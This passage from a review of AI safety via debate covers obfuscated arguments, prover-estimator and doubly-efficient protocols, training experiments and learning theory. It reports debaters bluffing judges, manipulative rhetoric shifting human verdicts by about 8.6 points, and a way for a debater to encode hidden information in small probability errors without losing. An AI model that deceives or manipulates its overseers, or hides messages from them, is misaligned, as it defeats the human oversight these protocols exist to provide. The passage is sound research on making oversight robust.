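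Khan and colleagues' results are closer to the first case. Pooling human verdicts from different debates about the same question raised accuracy from 88% to at least 95%, which could not have happened if the verdicts had been wrong on the same questions every time. But those debaters had not been trained against a judge, and nobody has published a similar analysis for debaters that had.

A critic facing a right answer should lose whatever it writes, so theory gives it no reason to be honest. Theory does predict that bluffing will fail, but bluffing worked in the MATS experiment and in the Google DeepMind runs without word limits. Those results contradict the prediction for real judges, though not the theorem, which assumes an infallible judge. The theorem also implies that extra turns should let the judge settle harder problems, yet in training, rebuttals have clearly helped only with Kenton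 and colleagues' weakened judge.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge, because real debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard to check that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both know there is one. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose in experiments with people.

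*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) proposes different rules. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

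Suppose Alice has written a large program with a bug that neither player can locate. Under the older rules, Bob had to find the bug to win. Now he can give low probabilities to Alice's claims that the parts work, and Alice loses unless she can show which probability is unreasonable. To win with a correct program, she has to supply enough tests to show that it probably works, even if Bob is unsure about any single test.

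The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can always win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims would not have a large effect on the truth of the main claim. It also guarantees that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

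Under these rules, Alice can therefore lose even though she is right, if the truth rests on a delicate argument and she can't find a stable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true delicate arguments from false ones.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, measure how delicate an argument is. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of catching her. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, as few as one of them may not, and his chance can be as low as one in 50.

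Li and colleagues call the inverse of this chance ρ, so ρ is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Under their rules, Alice loses if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob samples one subclaim and Alice has to break that one down in turn. After d levels, a person checks the last subclaim. If Alice's original answer is wrong, the chance of catching her is at least

1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this chance is 1 in 1,024. To be 95% sure of catching her, we need about 3,070 repetitions, each ending in a human check. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at every split, but it is still many checks for one question.

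The same figure suggests that if the program ran each debate only once during training, a lie could earn 1,023/1,024 of the reward for the truth, so the debater would have almost no incentive to be honest. The problem is worse in mathematics, because a proof usually fails if any step is wrong. An argument with 99 such steps has a ρ of 99, and random sampling does no better than checking every step. Debate can still work well on mathematics if the critic can find the wrong step, and the 2026 experiments relied on the critic to do this.

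Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. But their rules make honesty the best strategy for each player, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee: Bob has a good reply to each strategy that Alice commits to, but the reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues therefore expect their version to be easier to train, but they did not train any models.

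### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, presented at an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models under the prover-estimator rules, using QuALITY questions and showing the story to the estimator. The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The prover broke the claim that a particular answer was correct into subclaims, and the debate continued until it reached a simple one. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, then checked that subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

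The estimator trained every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts. The prover trained every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. Training ran for at most 100 iterations.

Neither model clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the final subclaim is barely related to the one before it, and the estimator's probabilities are all near 50%.

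Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions failed for structural reasons, not just because of scale. Three assumptions did fail in their experiment. The estimator was badly calibrated, the prover did not find good replies, and the larger models' checks were noisy.

The evidence for a structural cause is weak. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, so at most 20 times in 100 iterations, and its behaviour stayed almost identical to the starting model's. It therefore hadn't converged, although the abstract describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and the lack of any test for obfuscation among the limitations. They describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and an older form of debate, but report no results for either and no final accuracy on the questions.

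In the experiment, small models could not carry out the protocol under this training set-up. Whether honesty wins once models can carry it out remains untested.

### Judges who can be swayed

Theorists usually assume that people answer simple enough questions correctly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether manipulative rhetoric could change people's verdicts. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative tactic, such as padding its speeches, using needless jargon, committing logical fallacies or exploiting people's tendency to rely on what they read first.

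Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four individual tactics were all in the same direction, but none was statistically significant.

That is a large reward for a change of style, and a debater could earn it whether or not its answer was right. But the researchers kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the average effect of such tactics is probably smaller. Also, only one side used a tactic in each debate, whereas in self-play both copies of the model would learn it and the effects might partly cancel. The study contradicts the assumption that judges' errors are unrelated to how debaters argue, but it doesn't show that dishonest debaters beat honest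 ones.

### How little does the judge have to check?

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, the debaters argue about the outcome of a long computation in which some steps call on human judgment. One debater writes out the result of every step, and the other can stop the debate at any step that looks wrong. The judge then checks only that step. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, both debaters need only a polynomial amount of computation. But the first debater has to write out the whole argument, so the protocol works only where an argument of manageable length exists.

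If people always answered the same question in the same way, one human check would be enough. When their answers vary, the first debater states the probability of each result, and the judge estimates the disputed probability from

r = 192d² log 100

separate answers, where d is 150K, rounded up. K measures how strongly errors in the human judgments affect the final outcome. With K = 1 and a natural logarithm, r is about 20 million. The formula doesn't contain the length of the computation, which is the important theoretical result, but it shows how large a "constant" number of human checks can be. (Constants in proofs like this one are often much larger than necessary.)

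Holland and colleagues show that a debater can pursue another aim even when the verdict is correct. The judge tolerates small errors in the stated probabilities, up to about a sixth of a percentage point when K = 1. A debater can therefore alter many probabilities slightly to reveal information about an unrelated subject without losing the debate. The researchers propose extra checks for errors that persist over many steps.

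*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a more direct measure of the judge's work, called debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no question, this is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. The paper proves that the problems debate can efficiently decide are exactly those for which this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

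For a computation made of s simple logical steps, called gates, the number of bits is at most

log₂ s + 3

Suppose a circuit has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits that identify the gate, one bit for its claimed output and two for its inputs, or 23 bits in total. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, Alice loses. The judge can ignore the rest of the transcript, which is over a million bits long.

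The training experiments did not use this kind of debate.

| Assumption in the theory | Practice in the experiments |
|---|---|
| The judge reads a few bits | Judges read the whole transcript |
| Debaters split the question until one small claim is left | Debaters argued about the whole question, except in Guan and Hou's experiment |
| The judge settles that claim correctly | Judges made systematic errors, such as favouring longer arguments |
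| The players reach equilibrium | Only Kenton and colleagues checked whether learning had levelled off |

Kenton and colleagues also point out that their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was not. In the 23-bit example, by contrast, the debate ends when the critic exposes a false step. In their experiment, the proposer could have made a mistake and still reached the right answer, so the judge might have had to solve the problem to find out. This removes part of the advantage that a judge has in the theory.

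The prediction that a few checks are enough is untested. A test would need a judge that sees only the disputed step and a rule that a debater who makes a false step loses.

### Checks per debate and labels for training

A small number of checks per debate does not imply a small number of human labels for training. If a person gives every verdict, the total is

human checks = checks per debate × number of debates

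The results on query complexity limit the number of human judgments per debate, but not the number of debates that training needs. The MATS team's training run used 51,200 debates. If a person had checked one step in each, at one minute per step, the work would have taken about 850 hours and cost about $30,000 at the rate Khan and colleagues paid.

Debate with one human check per answer takes as many human judgments as direct labelling, but it could make each judgment easier and more accurate. To reduce the number of human judgments, the model would have to learn from fewer debates, or a model judge would have to replace people in most of them, and query complexity has no bearing on either.

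### How fast should debaters learn?

The number of debates depends on learning, for which game theory has standard results. Suppose that each player in a zero-sum game has N possible strategies and finds out after every game how well each would have done. If both players gradually favour the strategies that have done best, then after T games neither could improve on their average play by more than about

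√(2 ln N / T)

A classic result by Freund and Schapire, which Lechner and colleagues cite, shows that average play approaches equilibrium in this way.

A similar formula covers new questions. If the players trained on m questions chosen at random, then with 95% probability the win rate of every pairing of strategies on those questions is within

√(ln(40N²) / 2m)

of its win rate on new ones. In both formulas, halving the error takes four times as many games or questions, but squaring the number of strategies only doubles the number needed, or nearly so. With a million strategies, reaching an error of 5 percentage points takes about 11,000 games and 6,300 questions.

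Language models have far more strategies. If each possible setting of the NYU debater's eight billion 16-bit weights counts as a strategy, the first formula gives about 70 trillion games. The NYU team saw an improvement with about 5,000 branched debates. The formulas give upper limits that are too loose to predict anything for models of this size.

The theory's assumptions don't match training either. A debater learns only how its own speeches did, not how every possible speech would have done. The first formula also describes average play across all games, whereas a developer normally deploys the last version. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who keep switching to whatever beats the other's last move can average out to the ideal mixture even though neither settles on it.

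*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) addresses games with an enormous number of strategies. It assumes that each player can call on a procedure that finds a good strategy, and shows that adding noise helps the players learn efficiently. Noise also clearly helped in its debate experiments. Lechner and colleagues object that this approach assumes the answer at equilibrium is correct, and that its debaters never have to work out how the judge decides.

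The only evidence about the number of questions comes from Kenton and colleagues, who cut their training set to 20% of its original size. Under the second formula, that should raise the limit on the error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Performance on new problems got worse, but by much more for RLVR than for answer-only training. The formula can't explain this difference, because both methods trained the same model on the same problems.

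### Why a few checkpoints are not enough

Researchers could instead try to measure the speed of learning from saved versions of a debater. Suppose that judge accuracy is 70% after 100 steps, about 73% after 200 and 75% after 400. Two quite different curves fit these figures:

80 − 100/√T

76.7 − 667/T

At 200 steps, the first curve gives 72.9% and the second 73.3%. A test with 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so it couldn't distinguish them. Yet the first curve takes 10,000 steps to come within a point of its limit, while the second takes 667. Distinguishing them at 200 steps would require roughly 50,000 independent verdicts for each version.

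The predicted rates are untested. Anthropic published accuracies for three versions of its judge, which is enough to fit a curve with an unknown limit, scale and exponent, but not to test whether the curve is right. The NYU team had more versions of its debater, but they all came from a single training run.

### Learning from a judge that is sometimes wrong

Lechner and colleagues analyse learning from debate more directly. In their model, the debaters never see the right answers. They also don't know how the judge decides, and have to learn this from the verdicts. A mistake is a round in which the proposer gives the wrong answer.

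One of their examples has a single question and two possible pieces of evidence. One piece is conclusive, so the judge picks the correct answer if the proposer uses it. With the other, the judge adopts the critic's answer. The proposer doesn't know which piece is conclusive, so it starts with a random answer and a random piece of evidence, and keeps any combination that wins. There is a 25% chance that it starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive evidence. If the critic then agrees with it, the proposer wins and keeps giving the wrong answer forever. If the critic always disagrees, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

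Theorists have often judged a critic by its worst-case losses. By that standard, a critic that always agrees is as good as any other, because a perfect proposer would beat them all. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses the critic could have avoided. Rewards in actual training already push the critic to attack, so the example of the agreeable critic is mainly a warning to theorists. But Lechner and colleagues also construct a case where opponents who meet their standard can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

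Their result on unreliable judges matters more for training. Suppose the best possible learner makes at most d mistakes when every verdict is right. For some problems, k wrong verdicts can then force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, whereas k wrong ordinary labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run. Ignoring constant factors, if d is 10 and 100 verdicts are wrong, debate could lead to around 1,000 mistakes, compared with about 140 for direct labelling on a problem of similar difficulty.

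The theory's predictions are for worst cases, where problems are designed to be hard and errors are placed where they do the most damage. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge made many errors, but the proposer still improved. No experiment has varied the number of wrong verdicts in debate training, though this would be easy to do by flipping a known share of all verdicts at random.

### Have any debaters reached equilibrium?

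The best available evidence that debate training stabilizes comes from matches Kenton and colleagues ran between proposers and critics from different points in training. Proposers stopped improving consistently against the same critic after about 40% of the run, and critics stopped improving against the same proposer even earlier.

These matches do not show that the players reached equilibrium. They covered only debates with a 100-word limit on critiques. They also paired versions no more than 5% of the run apart, so they could miss a slow cycle in which the final critic has forgotten how to beat an early proposer. The players may also have stopped before finding better strategies because of poor feedback or shared weights.

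A stricter test would be to freeze the final proposer and train a new critic against it, using the game's own reward. If the new critic won many more verdicts than the original one, the players had not reached equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues did train critics against a frozen proposer, but those critics' rewards depended on the correct answers, so the results don't show whether the players had reached equilibrium.

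Debate training leveled off at about 75% accuracy, while RLVR brought the same starting model to 77%. The model could therefore have learned to answer more questions correctly than it did through debate. Either the players had not reached equilibrium, or honest play doesn't always win with this judge, and it is impossible to tell which from the published matches.
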